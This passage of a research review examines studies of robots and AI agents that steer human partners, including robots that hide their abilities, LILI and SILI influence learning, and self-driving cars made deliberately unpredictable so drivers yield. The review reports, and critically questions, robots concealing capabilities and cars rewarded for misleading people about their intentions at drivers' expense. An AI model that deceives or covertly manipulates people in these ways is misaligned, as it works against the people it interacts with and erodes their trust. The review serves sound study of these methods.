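In each turn, players chose whether to use the help. Groups with no AI, from an earlier experiment, had achieved 53.7% of the possible gain. Access to the advisor added 0.6 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the delegate 8.4. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant, and not after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). In simulation, groups made up entirely of the AI agents reached 59.5%, so the help was "superhuman" in a limited sense.

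Players asked the advisor for about 55% of their offers and sent its recommendation unchanged 71% of the time, so only about 39% of the offers in those games were the advisor's own proposals. Coached players kept their original response to an offer 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended something else. Yet 44% of people said they would choose the advisor again, compared with 19% for the delegate and 21% for no help. Many of them wanted to keep control. Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that the model was better than people at the game, so some may have declined good help because they had no reason to trust it.

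A delegate replaces its user's decision, so a higher score for that user is not evidence of steering. Its offers may still have influenced the other players. People in this game tend to propose cautious, even swaps, while delegates proposed larger, more uneven trades that gave the person receiving the offer a bigger gain. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer scored higher in those games than people in the groups without AI, but the difference was again not significant after correction. If the effect is real, the model helped these players by offering them better trades, and it did not need to explain them.

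### Whether concealment can pay

A silent robot can also choose how much its actions reveal about its abilities. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) argues that a robot with the same goal as its partner sometimes does better by hiding what it can do. The paper calls a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it whatever its abilities are. A transparent robot chooses movements that reveal its abilities, and this may slow the task.

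In the simplest example from Sagheb and colleagues, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2 for five steps. Ending at 0 earns 1 point and ending at 2 earns 2. Each step, the person can move 0.2 in either direction or stay still, and the robot moves 0.1. A "capable" robot can go both ways, but a "confused" one can only go left. The pair starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. The researchers calculate that both kinds of robot should go left, which earns 1 point and never shows the person which kind they have.

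This result depends on the person learning slowly. Only a capable robot can move right, so one step to the right should show the person that the robot is capable. Suppose the person also moves right on the first step. With a capable robot, the pair is then at 0.9 and can still reach 2. With a confused one, the pair is at 0.7 and can still get back to 0. This plan earns 1.2 points on average, more than going left from the start. But the simulated person doesn't conclude from one step that the robot is capable. In a variant of the example in which the capable robot does reveal itself, the person finishes only 40% sure that it is capable.

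Even a perfect learner sometimes gains nothing from knowing that the robot is capable. For example, a pair that starts at 0.4 can't reach 2 in five steps. In their wider simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opaque behaviour was optimal less often as the task got longer or the person learned faster, though it was still sometimes best for a perfect learner in very short tasks.

They then tested 43 people in short tasks, some sharing control of a simulated car online and others building a block tower with a robot arm. People scored higher with the opaque robots and rated them about the same as the transparent ones. The designers gave the transparent robot a bonus for revealing what it could do, so it would give up some of the team's score for clarity. Neither robot could speak, and a capable robot that said "I can reach the far blocks" would not have to exaggerate any movement. The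 experiments support avoiding slow signals in short tasks, but they don't show that people do better when nobody tells them what the robot can do.

### When silent steering has an advantage

Acting can be faster than speaking because one movement can both advance the task and show the person what to do. In the table study, many people switched without any spoken prompt. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) describes a robot that carries an object with a person and negotiates a route past obstacles through its actions on the object. Proposing each turn aloud would take longer, and the person can already feel which way the robot is going. Acting has the greatest advantage when both sides know the options and only need to agree on one.

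Acting without speaking also helps when the human and robot share no language, or when the robot cannot easily put its reasons into words. HERB's designers had to write its sentences, and turning a numerical reward into an explanation is difficult. Visible signals can partly replace speech. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a robot's visual behaviour guided participants towards its intended actions without speech. Such a robot still shows people its intentions, so its behaviour is closer to an explicit suggestion than that of a robot that quietly blocks one of their options.

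The third possible advantage of acting silently is that it could work on people who would refuse if asked. The table study doesn't support this, because everyone in the commanding group switched, including those who would probably have resisted the robot's actions. People did resist when the robot claimed to know best without giving a reason, but a better reason overcame most of that resistance. Someone who refuses even a clear request may have noticed something the robot has missed, and a robot that steers them silently never hears the objection.

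People may become less likely to follow a robot's commands if it gives them every day. Participants in the HERB study did the task twice, and each person in the kitchen study worked with several robots, so neither study shows how people respond to daily commands.

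## Air hockey and lane merging: influencing the same person repeatedly

HERB's model treats a person's adaptability as fixed during a task, and HERB discarded its estimate between pairs of trials. This limits a robot that meets the same person every day, because people remember what it did last time and change their play. A robot that can predict these changes can also choose its current actions to steer them.

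In air hockey and lane merging, unlike in carrying a table together, the two sides want different things. Air hockey players are opponents, and in the driving studies the person earned points for making progress along the road while the autonomous car tried to make them yield. The experiments are therefore good evidence about whether influence lasts, but weaker evidence that it helps the pair.

### Learning a strategy the robot never sees

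*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). It divides a repeated task into separate interactions, such as one shot in air hockey or one attempt to pass another car. The partner's latent strategy, written z, stays the same during an interaction but can change before the next one, depending on what the robot did. The robot never observes z, so it must infer it from the results of its own actions.

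LILI has three main parts, all neural networks:

- The encoder takes a record of the last interaction, including the robot's actions and rewards, and turns it into eight numbers. These are its prediction of z for the next interaction.
- The decoder takes those eight numbers, together with a situation and an action from the next interaction, and predicts the situation that followed and the reward the robot received.
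- The policy chooses the robot's action from the current situation and the eight numbers.

The decoder lets the robot learn about z without anyone labelling the partner's strategies. Suppose an opponent shoots left after the robot blocks on the right, and right after it blocks on the left. If the encoder produces the same numbers in both cases, the decoder can't tell whether moving the paddle left will earn a reward. Training adjusts the two networks to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible, so the encoder learns to separate the cases. Formally, the networks maximise the sum of

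log p(next state, reward | state, action, τⁱ⁻¹)

over all the steps of all the recorded interactions, where τⁱ⁻¹ is the record of the interaction before. The eight numbers don't have to match anything a person would recognise as a strategy, as long as they help to predict what happens.

The policy then maximises the total reward over all interactions:

Σᵢ γⁱ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ)]

The inner sum adds up the rewards within interaction i, and the outer sum adds up these totals across interactions, with a discount factor γ for later ones. The outer sum makes influence worthwhile, just as a long enough task made it worthwhile to lead a person from A to B. LILI has to learn from experience how its partner responds. It gets no extra reward for changing the partner's strategy, so it does this only if it expects more reward later.

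Xie and colleagues also built a version that isn't trained to influence the partner. It predicts the partner's next strategy in the same way but maximises only the reward from the current interaction. Comparing the two versions shows how much steering the partner improves on prediction alone.

A simulated chase shows the difference influence makes. The robot has to reach a hidden target on a circle, starting from a point that is closer to some parts of the circle than others. After each interaction the target moves about 11 degrees, clockwise if the robot finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside. The version without influence reached the target accurately each time, even when it was far away. LILI instead finished slightly inside or outside the circle to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. These small misses reduced its reward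 less than long trips would have, and LILI did almost as well as an agent that could see the target.

In the other simulations, which included landing a spacecraft and passing another car, the two versions performed equally well. Every strategy the partner could adopt was equally good for the robot, so it had nothing to gain by changing the partner's strategy.

### What the air hockey robot achieved

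In the air hockey experiment, one robot arm used LILI to block shots from another. The striker's rule was to aim away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker was not told where the next shot would go.

| Blocking robot | Shots blocked |
|---|---|
| Moving at random | 18% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 44% |
| LILI | 91% |

The robot trained with plain reinforcement learning used the same learning algorithm as LILI but had no representation of the opponent's strategy. It learned to defend one half of the table. Most of LILI's advantage over it probably came from predicting the next shot, which doesn't require influencing the opponent.

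To test influence, Xie and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for blocking shots on the left. Against the version without influence, the striker divided its shots evenly among left, middle and right. Against LILI, it sent 41% to the left. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so no blocker could have drawn more than half of the shots to the left. LILI earned an average reward of 1.15 per shot, about 15% more than the 1.00 earned without influence (both ±0.05).

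The researchers then tested two robots against a human expert, who practised for ten minutes before taking 40 recorded shots at each. The robot with plain reinforcement learning blocked 18 (45%), and LILI blocked 29 (73%). But this was the version of LILI without influence, so the result shows that the robot could predict a person's shots, not steer them. The expert also aimed away from where the robot had last blocked, as the robot striker had done, so the test did not show whether LILI could learn a strategy a person chose freely.

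Xie and colleagues had intended to use the full version with people, but it proved too brittle in a pilot. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, so it often failed when a person's shot was slightly off. Pandemic lab restrictions also prevented a planned study with at least ten participants. The 41% figure therefore describes influence over a scripted robot, and the paper contains no evidence of influence over a person.

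### Steering a partner towards a stable strategy

A partner who changes strategy constantly is hard to learn from, because the robot may see each strategy only a few times. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest that the robot first make its partner more predictable. Their example is a pair of volleyball players who both hesitate when the ball lands between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to go for the ball, and both can then concentrate on winning the point.

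Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), uses LILI's encoder and decoder and adds a reward for stability:

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

The stability reward is the negative of the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies. In the version that worked most consistently, the encoder sorts strategies into a fixed number of types, and the robot loses one point whenever the type changes. The weight on stability, β, ranges from 0, where the robot is rewarded only for the task, to 1, where it is rewarded only for keeping the partner's strategy the same.

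In one simulated task, a speaker uses code words to tell the robot which goal to go to. If the robot passes near the speaker, the speaker keeps the same code next time. Otherwise the speaker picks a new one at random. Passing near the speaker requires a detour, which lowers reward before it brings any benefit. SILI learned to make the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI began to make it after about 1,250 but stopped because its task reward fell. The stability reward helped SILI keep making the detour despite the initial loss. A leading robot also incurs this kind of loss in the two-strategy task.

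SILI also learned a driving convention. If the robot moved into the left lane early enough to pass, the slower driver kept right the next time. If the robot moved late or passed in another lane, the driver cut into the lane where the robot had last passed. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision. This task is closer to teamwork than blocking pucks is, because both drivers benefit from avoiding crashes.

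But a stable partner may have a poor strategy. In the two-strategy task, a person who always does A is perfectly stable. Leading them to B changes their strategy once, which reduces the robot's reward by β. Over n rounds, staying with A earns 3n(1 − β), and leading earns 4(n − 1)(1 − β) − β. Leading is better only if n is above 4 + β/(1 − β). This threshold is five rounds if β is 0.5 and 13 if β is 0.9, and leading is never better if β is 1. A stability reward is most useful with a partner who keeps switching, and it works against the robot with one who is stuck in a poor habit. Wang and colleagues note that stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run if one of the stable strategies is the best one for the robot. They tested SILI only in simulation and left how to stabilise a person's behaviour to future work.

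### Why drivers stop yielding

Research on cars that influence drivers builds on *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a 2016 paper by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. Their car could edge into a lane so that the driver there made room, or back up at an intersection to encourage the other driver to go first.

Such methods often model driving as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other gives the best reply. The robot predicts how the driver would respond to each of its possible actions, then chooses the action with the best result for itself. It ignores earlier meetings with the driver when making these predictions, so it predicts the same response on the thirtieth merge as on the first.

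Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this assumption with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. People earned points for moving along the road, staying on it and avoiding collisions, while the car's reward rose as the person slowed down. The simulator group first practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so that better driving skill would not look like resistance to the car.

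Online, people chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, and they learned to ignore the car. They passed significantly more often in the last interaction than in the first on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout they rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In the simulator, people learned to anticipate and avoid the car, and by the last interaction they got significantly farther along the road in all three settings.

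A simple calculation shows why a driver might do this. Suppose the driver gains 1 point by going first, gets 0 for yielding and loses 10 in a collision. A driver who refuses to yield goes first if the car gives way and crashes if it doesn't, so refusing is worthwhile if the chance of the car giving way is above 10/11, or about 91%. A driver can't be that confident on first meeting the car, but can be after seeing it back off many times, and the car then loses its influence. If the car gave way only half the time, at random, yielding would remain the driver's better choice however often they met.

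The car in this study steered people toward actions that lowered their own score. In the two-strategy task, a person who has moved from A to B earns more by staying there, so that influence could last without further effort from the robot. The table-carrying results fit this explanation. Everyone who had adapted to HERB kept to the better way of turning the table, but only some followed HERB again in the hallway, where neither side was better. The driving study shows that influence fades when it works against the person, but it doesn't test whether influence that benefits both would fade too.

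### Staying influential by being hard to predict

Sagheb and colleagues tried to keep the robot car's influence by making its behaviour harder to anticipate. They considered adding random noise to its actions, varying its paths, and choosing actions that left people unsure about its goal. The last method gave the robot a bonus for the person's uncertainty, measured as entropy. For a question with two possible answers, entropy is highest when the person thinks each is equally likely and zero when they are certain. The researchers describe this method as misleading people, for example about whether the robot is trying to avoid a collision. In highway simulations, it slowed all five types of simulated driver more than the original method or random noise did.

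They then tested it with 11 people and a drone. Participants walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower, and the drone repeatedly crossed their path. The standard drone always gave way once the person came within a set distance. The less predictable drone switched at random between a larger distance and a smaller one. Each participant crossed paths with each drone 25 times. The less predictable drone spent significantly less time reversing out of people's way, which was the study's measure of influence.

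The evidence that the standard drone's influence faded was weaker. The drone reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The result of the main comparison is also less certain than the test implies. The test used 328 pairs of measurements, more than the 275 that 11 people and 25 crossings would provide, and it treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent.

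The drone lost less time, but the people may have lost more, since the experiment did not measure how long they took to build the tower. People who are unsure whether a drone will stop have a good reason to wait, and a drone that sometimes yields only at the smaller distance also leaves less room for error.

### A model of how reactions change

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) replaces the fixed driver with one whose reactions change over time. It describes the person with two hidden states. The short-term state, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The long-term state, φ, is the set of rules by which the person changes strategy. For example, φ might start as "slow down if the car merges" and become "accelerate if the car merges" after many merges.

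The model has three equations for the person:

- their action depends on the situation and z
- the next z depends on the situation, both sides' actions, the current z and φ
- the next φ depends on the situation, both sides' actions and the current φ

The robot sees the cars' positions and the person's past actions but not z or φ, so the problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, like HERB's. Unlike HERB, the robot also has to plan for how its behaviour will change the person's rules, because a merge that succeeds today may make later merges harder.

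Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplified versions of this model. LILI learns how z changes but assumes φ never does. If an air hockey opponent stopped aiming away from the last block and adopted a new rule, LILI would have to learn the new pattern from further play. The Stackelberg method leaves out φ and assumes the person can see what the robot is about to do. The 2025 paper also presents the unpredictable drone as a simplified version of the framework and reports the same experiment with the same 11 people, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about the drone.

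In one simulation, the driver became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six interactions, and became defensive again after a crash. Over 100 interactions, the full framework slowed this driver more than the Stackelberg method did and had fewer collisions. In a second simulation, a robot and a simulated person reached for objects on a table, and the robot earned a reward if both reached for the same one. It got the person to choose its preferred object more often than a method that, like LILI, ignored changes in φ. This task was cooperative rather than competitive, but no real person took part.

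Twenty people then drove a simulated car alongside the autonomous one. Each person completed 180 trials, meeting each of three versions of the autonomous car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the Stackelberg method, another added random noise to it, and the third used the full framework. At first, all three slowed people or made them yield. By the end, people had learned to avoid being influenced by the first two, but the car with the full framework still crossed the intersection ahead of them. Over the whole study, people made significantly less progress with the full framework than with either alternative.

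Participants also rated the cars from 1 to 7. They found the car with the full framework significantly harder to predict and felt more strongly that they had changed their driving because of it. The researchers did not ask whether participants resented this influence, trusted the car or would want to share a road with it.

### Trading influence against trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, did ask about trust. Several of them had worked on the earlier driving studies. They were concerned that a car that stays influential by being unpredictable would lose people's trust. In their task, the autonomous car starts ahead of the person in the next lane and tries to merge in front of them. The merge succeeds if the person yields and fails if the person keeps their speed or accelerates to close the gap.

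BAIT also uses a short-term and a long-term hidden state. The short-term state is how much the person currently cares about making progress compared with avoiding a collision. The long-term state, φ, ranges from 0, where the person expects the car to be assertive, to 1, where they expect it to give way. Someone who expects the car to give way tends to drive more aggressively.

To estimate these, the car keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each one, 50 guesses about the person's current priorities. It gives more weight to guesses that fit how the person has just driven. For φ, it also uses the gap between the cars and how fast the gap is closing, because a car that has just merged aggressively is likely to seem assertive. It then simulates 100 possible five-step sequences of its own actions and chooses among them using two cost functions.

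The influence cost is low if the person is unsure whether the car will give way, with a slight preference for thinking that it won't. The trust cost is low if the person can tell what the car will do, with a slight preference for expecting it to give way. With H for the entropy of φ in bits, the costs in the experiments were

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

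| How likely the person thinks the car is to give way (φ) | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is lowest when the person thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the car will give way. The trust cost is highest close to that same point, so the car can't minimize both at once. A weight β sets the balance, from 0 for pure trust to 1 for pure influence. Whatever the weight, the planner rejects any sequence of actions that makes a collision or a failed merge too likely.

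Mun and colleagues tested three versions of the car. The transparent car always used the trust cost, and the influence car always used the influence cost. The adaptive car chose between them for each merge. It used the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or if φ was above 0.7, and the trust cost otherwise. This limits unpredictability to times when people have started to take advantage of the car.

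Simulated drivers made about 22% less progress with the influence car than with the transparent one. Mun and colleagues also simulated a car that clearly signalled it would not give way. Drivers made as much progress with it as with the transparent car, and the researchers conclude that unpredictability matters for influence, not whether the car seems assertive. But this result follows largely from how they programmed the simulated driver, which becomes cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive after being fairly sure for a while, whichever way it expects the car to behave. A real driver who is certain that a car won't stop may well get out of its way.

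### What 30 drivers thought of the car

Thirty people drove 20 merges with each of the three versions, using a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. The table gives their median ratings of each version on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Transparent | Adaptive | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
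| It made me tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the influence car (p = 0.013), but its median trust rating was still below the middle of the scale. Mun and colleagues describe the adaptive car as preserving trust, but people trusted it less than the transparent car and felt as uneasy with it as with the influence car. People found the transparent car easier to anticipate than the adaptive one (median 6 versus 4).

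People yielded more to the adaptive car than to the transparent one, as measured by how far they got along the road. With the transparent car, they made more progress over repeated merges because they learned that it would give way. The adaptive and influence cars did not differ significantly (p = 0.81), and the researchers treat them as equally effective. The adaptive car seems better than the influence car because people trusted it more and yielded to it by a similar amount.

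Mun and colleagues left the earlier unpredictable method from Sagheb and colleagues out of the user study because it had matched the influence car in simulation. The ratings therefore apply to that method only if people would also perceive it as similar to the influence car. Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a real electric vehicle, which merged in front of a human-driven car ten times. This shows that the method works fast enough for a real car, but it doesn't show that the method keeps people's trust on the road.

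HERB's trust ratings were more encouraging, probably because it influenced people by showing them another way to finish the same job. The influence car relied on people being unsure whether it would stop, so lower trust in its safety was predictable.

### Who gains when a driver yields

In all these driving studies, success meant that the person yielded, slowed down or made less progress. Sagheb and colleagues similarly define a robot's behaviour as influential if it increases the robot's expected reward and makes the person act differently, regardless of the person's own result.

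We can separate the robot's gain from the pair's by adding their scores. In the study with 20 drivers, the robot car lost points in proportion to the person's speed and lost 10 for a collision. In the robot's model, the person gained points in proportion to the same speed, lost 10 for leaving the road and lost 100 for a collision. Adding the two scores cancels the speed terms and leaves a loss of 110 for each collision and 10 for leaving the road. Slowing the driver therefore only moves points from the person to the robot, and the pair's total rises only if the person collides or leaves the road less often.

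By that measure, the full framework helped at the intersection, where it had significantly fewer collisions than both alternatives. On the highway, it had about as many collisions as the version with random noise, so the extra influence brought the pair no clear benefit over that version. Sagheb and colleagues suggest the results differed because people have clearer expectations about who goes first at an intersection, while highway drivers could weave between lanes to get past.

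A car that slows someone speeding towards roadworks could still be useful, and the researchers mention speeding as a reason for influencing drivers. But the reward they used always favours a slower driver, even below the speed limit, and would be highest if the person drove backwards. A designer who wants safe speeds would have to reward those speeds specifically.

Yielding to a merging car can also reduce the two cars' combined travel time, but the number of times people yield doesn't show whether it did. Suppose the autonomous car would otherwise wait ten seconds for another gap, and letting it in delays the human driver by two. Yielding then saves the pair eight seconds. If the next gap is only two seconds away and the driver has to brake hard and loses ten seconds, yielding adds eight seconds to their combined time. Both merges would count as successes in the BAIT study, which measured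 the person's progress but did not report combined travel time.

These drivers also don't fit the definition of a suboptimal partner. The experimenters told them to make progress safely, and a driver who learns to pass the car without a collision is improving at that task. To show that influence improves joint performance on the road, a study would have to give both cars a shared goal, such as the lowest total delay without collisions, and compare the result with that of a car that only adapts.

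## A cooking game: learning to influence from recorded human play

In the driving studies, slowing a driver down mostly raised the car's score at the driver's expense. A cooperative game avoids this because both players share one score. Hong, Levine and Dragan used such a game in their 2023 study, the source of the plate and onion examples in the first section, and trained their agents only on recordings of people playing with each other. In the first of their two experiments, none of the recorded players knew the goal that the agent would later have to steer its partner toward.

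### The game and the recordings

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game set in a shared kitchen. Two players put three ingredients (onions or tomatoes) in a pot, then put the cooked soup on a plate and deliver it. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or pick up or put down an item.

Every soup normally earns the same reward, but Hong and colleagues changed the rules for the agent. In one kitchen layout, Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. In another, Forced Coordination, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes. The people who later tested the agents were not told about these bonuses, because the researchers wanted to see what an agent could do through its actions alone. Someone who delivered onion soups in Forced Coordination was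 therefore playing well by the rules they knew, but missing the bonus that counted toward the team's score.

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing 20 games of 1,200 steps each under the ordinary rules. They also recorded five games in which one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters. The other player did not know about the reward and could not predict what their partner would do, so these games contained more mistakes and more items left in unusual places. The 25 games total 30,000 steps.

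The people in these recordings were not deliberately steering toward the new goals, because they had no bonus for doing so. The recordings do show every position and delivery, so the researchers could recalculate the reward at each step as if the bonus had applied. This relabelling turns ordinary games into training data for a new task, but the recorded behaviour stays the same.

Offline reinforcement learning means learning only from recordings, without trying actions out on people or in a simulator. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps collecting new experience with its latest policy, which can be expensive in robotics or education and dangerous in driving or healthcare. An offline learner instead trains on a fixed dataset, and its policy is deployed only after training. The usual alternative for team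 games is a simulator. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, uses simulated partners saved at different stages of their own training. These partners may not have the habits of real people, and those habits are what a steering agent has to change.

### How value travels back through separate games

Hong and colleagues used a method based on a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate toward a target:

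target = reward now + γ × the highest Q-value available in the next situation

Because the target uses the value of the next situation, a reward at the end of one game can raise the value of an action in another game if the two games pass through similar situations. Researchers call this stitching.

In the plate example, suppose a soup earns 10 points if the agent delivers it and 20 if the partner does. In one recorded game, a player put a plate on the counter near their partner, who ignored it, and no soup was delivered. In another, a player kept the plate and delivered the soup themselves. In three others, a plate was already near the partner, who picked it up and delivered the soup. No recorded player put down a plate that their partner then used.

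Let γ be 0.9 per stage, roughly the discount over ten steps at the study's value of 0.99 per step. All estimates start at zero, and training goes through the recordings three times.

| Situation and what happens | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner has the plate and delivers the soup | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plate lies near the partner, and the agent fetches ingredients | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
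| Agent holds the plate and puts it down near the partner | 0 | 0 | 12.15 |
| Agent has the plate at the pot and delivers the soup | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent holds the plate and keeps it | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The 13.5 is 0.75 × 0.9 × 20, where 0.75 is the share of cases in which the partner uses a nearby plate. After the second pass, keeping the plate still looks better. After the third, the value of the partner's delivery is included in the estimate for putting the plate down, which becomes the better action. An agent that copied the recorded players would not learn to put the plate down, because the only player who did so earned nothing.

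The agent treats the partner as part of the environment and has no separate model of persuasion. The recordings show how often a person reacts to a nearby plate. In this example, putting the plate down is better than keeping it if the partner uses it more than 56% of the time. The method therefore depends on new partners reacting roughly as the recorded ones did.

### Why untried actions look too good

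The example works because recorded players tried every action in the table at least once. But in most situations they tried only one or two of the six available actions, and the neural network has to estimate the values of the others from similar situations.

Suppose the recorded action is worth 10 and the five untried ones are each worth 8. If the guess for each untried action is independently and equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 too low, there is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one comes out at 12. The agent then chooses that action and gets 8 instead of 10. The error also spreads to the previous situation, because its target uses the highest Q-value, which is the false 12.

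An agent that could practise would try the action, find it is worth 8 and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify the lack of this correction as the main reason ordinary methods fail on recorded data. In a team task, many of the wrong estimates would be about how people react. For example, an agent might overvalue standing in front of the pot because no recorded player stood there long enough to annoy a teammate.

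### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training error. With a weight w, the network minimises

w × (average Q of the actions the agent would choose − average Q of the actions the recorded players chose) + ½ × average (Q − target)²

The penalty grows if the agent gives high values to its own preferred actions and low values to those in the recordings. If the estimate for each action in a situation can change independently, the minimum is

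Q = target − w × (agent's share ÷ recorded share − 1)

Here the agent's share is how often its policy chooses the action, and the recorded share is how often people chose it. Suppose half of the recorded players with a plate put it down, the agent's policy always does so, and w is 1. The estimate for putting the plate down falls from 12.15 to 11.15 and the estimate for keeping it rises from 9 to 10, so the agent still puts the plate down.

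If only one recorded player in ten put the plate down, the same penalty cuts the estimate to 3.15, and the agent moves away from the better action. The two estimates are equal when the agent puts the plate down about 38% of the time. With w at 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the agent always puts it down. Steering moves are likely to be rare in the recordings, so a penalty strong enough to remove overestimates can also remove some useful influence. Stitching still works under the penalty because CQL lowers the value of actions that people rarely took in a given situation, not of sequences that nobody completed.

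Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough w, the method is very unlikely to overestimate the average value of the agent's policy. Individual estimates can still be too high, like the 10 for keeping the plate. With more data, w can be smaller. In their experiments, CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods, and on several datasets of human demonstrations it was the only method that did better than plain imitation.

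Kumar and colleagues' main proofs assume that the recordings include every action at least sometimes in each recorded situation. The cooking game probably doesn't meet this condition, because 64 numbers describe each situation and few situations would recur exactly in 30,000 steps. The proofs also cover only the situations in the recordings. Kumar and colleagues warn that the finished policy may reach situations outside them, which is quite likely for an agent that succeeds in changing its partner's behaviour.

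Hong and colleagues used a version that replaces the first average with a soft maximum over all six actions, log Σ exp(Q), which also covers actions that nobody tried. If a recorded action has an estimate of 10 and a single untried one has 12, the penalty before weighting is 2.13. Lowering the untried action's estimate to 8 reduces the penalty to 0.13.

*Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI* addresses a related problem with human data. People usually give only a little feedback about their preferences and can't take part in the agent's training. Its method alternates between learning preferences from that feedback and restoring the agent's general ability to cooperate. The benchmark was again based on Overcooked.

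### Experiment one: new tricks from old games

The first experiment compared the offline agent with two agents trained by imitation. One copied what the recorded players did in each situation. The other did the same but learned only from the ten highest-scoring games. Ten people tested the agents, and the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps for each agent on each layout.

The offline agent outscored both imitation agents on the ordinary task, and by a wider margin on the tasks with a bonus. Hong and colleagues explain that an imitation agent can't do better than the pairs it copies, who often divided the work badly.

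The best evidence of a new strategy is a game in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where soups earned double if the person delivered them. The agent moved a plate to the counter near its partner and went to get ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was holding an onion, dropped it, plated the soup and was then well placed to deliver it. The researchers checked the recordings and found no instance of this sequence, but they did find its parts, including players who picked up a plate by mistake and put it back on a counter.

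One such game shows that the agent can influence a person, but not how often it did so. The average scores reflect every way the offline agent played better, not only its influence. It also outscored the imitation agents on the ordinary task, which had no hidden bonus, so some of its advantage came from better play or smoother coordination.

The wider lead on the bonus tasks is also ambiguous. The agent that copied all 25 games had no way to use information about the bonus, while the offline agent trained on the doubled rewards. An agent that knows about the bonus can earn more by changing its own choices, for example by putting only tomatoes in the pot or leaving the delivery to the person, even if the person behaves as before. In the air hockey study, Xie and colleagues compared their agent with one that predicted the opponent but planned only for the current shot. A similar comparison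 here, with an agent that knew about the bonus but could not plan to change its partner, would have separated the effect of knowing about the bonus from the effect of influencing the person.

The rules also limit how much the bonus can add. Without delivering more soups, a pair can double its score only if no soup earned the bonus before. If half already did, for instance because the person delivered half of the soups anyway, the score can rise by at most 33%, and any larger increase would have to come from delivering more soups. To judge the size of the steering effect, we would therefore need the number of soups and the share that earned the bonus, as well as the total score.

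### Experiment two: tracking the partner during a game

Leaving a plate nearby can work without the agent knowing much about its partner's plans. Blocking the way to the onions requires knowing more, because it wastes the agent's time if the partner is already heading for the tomatoes.

Suppose the agent loses 4 points of its own work each time it blocks the partner, and a block turns the partner toward the tomatoes 80% of the time, earning a 20-point bonus. The table shows the average gain each time the partner goes to fetch an ingredient.

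| What the agent does | Partner heads for onions half the time | Partner heads for onions one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Never blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Always blocks | 4 | −2.4 |
| Blocks only when the partner heads for onions | 6 | 1.2 |

Always blocking helps an agent at first but hurts it once the partner has changed. An agent that can tell where the partner is going does better both before and after the change.

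The second experiment used two layouts in which players can get in each other's way, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. In both, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 new games of 1,200 steps for each layout. This time, one player knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that they lacked some information. The informed players had a reason to influence their partners, so these recordings do contain attempts at steering. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can time its influence well, not whether it can invent a new kind. The researchers did not test both abilities in one agent.

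To track the partner, they trained an encoder and a decoder like those in LILI, the air hockey method. The encoder turns the last four situations into eight numbers for the partner's latent strategy, z, and the decoder uses them to predict the next situation. The training objective is

log p(next situation | situation, action, z) − distance between the new estimate of z and the previous one

The distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It discourages large jumps in the estimate. If the old and new estimates are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the distance is 2. The jump is then worthwhile only if it makes what the person did at least 7.4 times as probable. The researchers simplified the decoder to predict only which of the six actions the person would take, because the partner's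 strategy affects little else from one step to the next.
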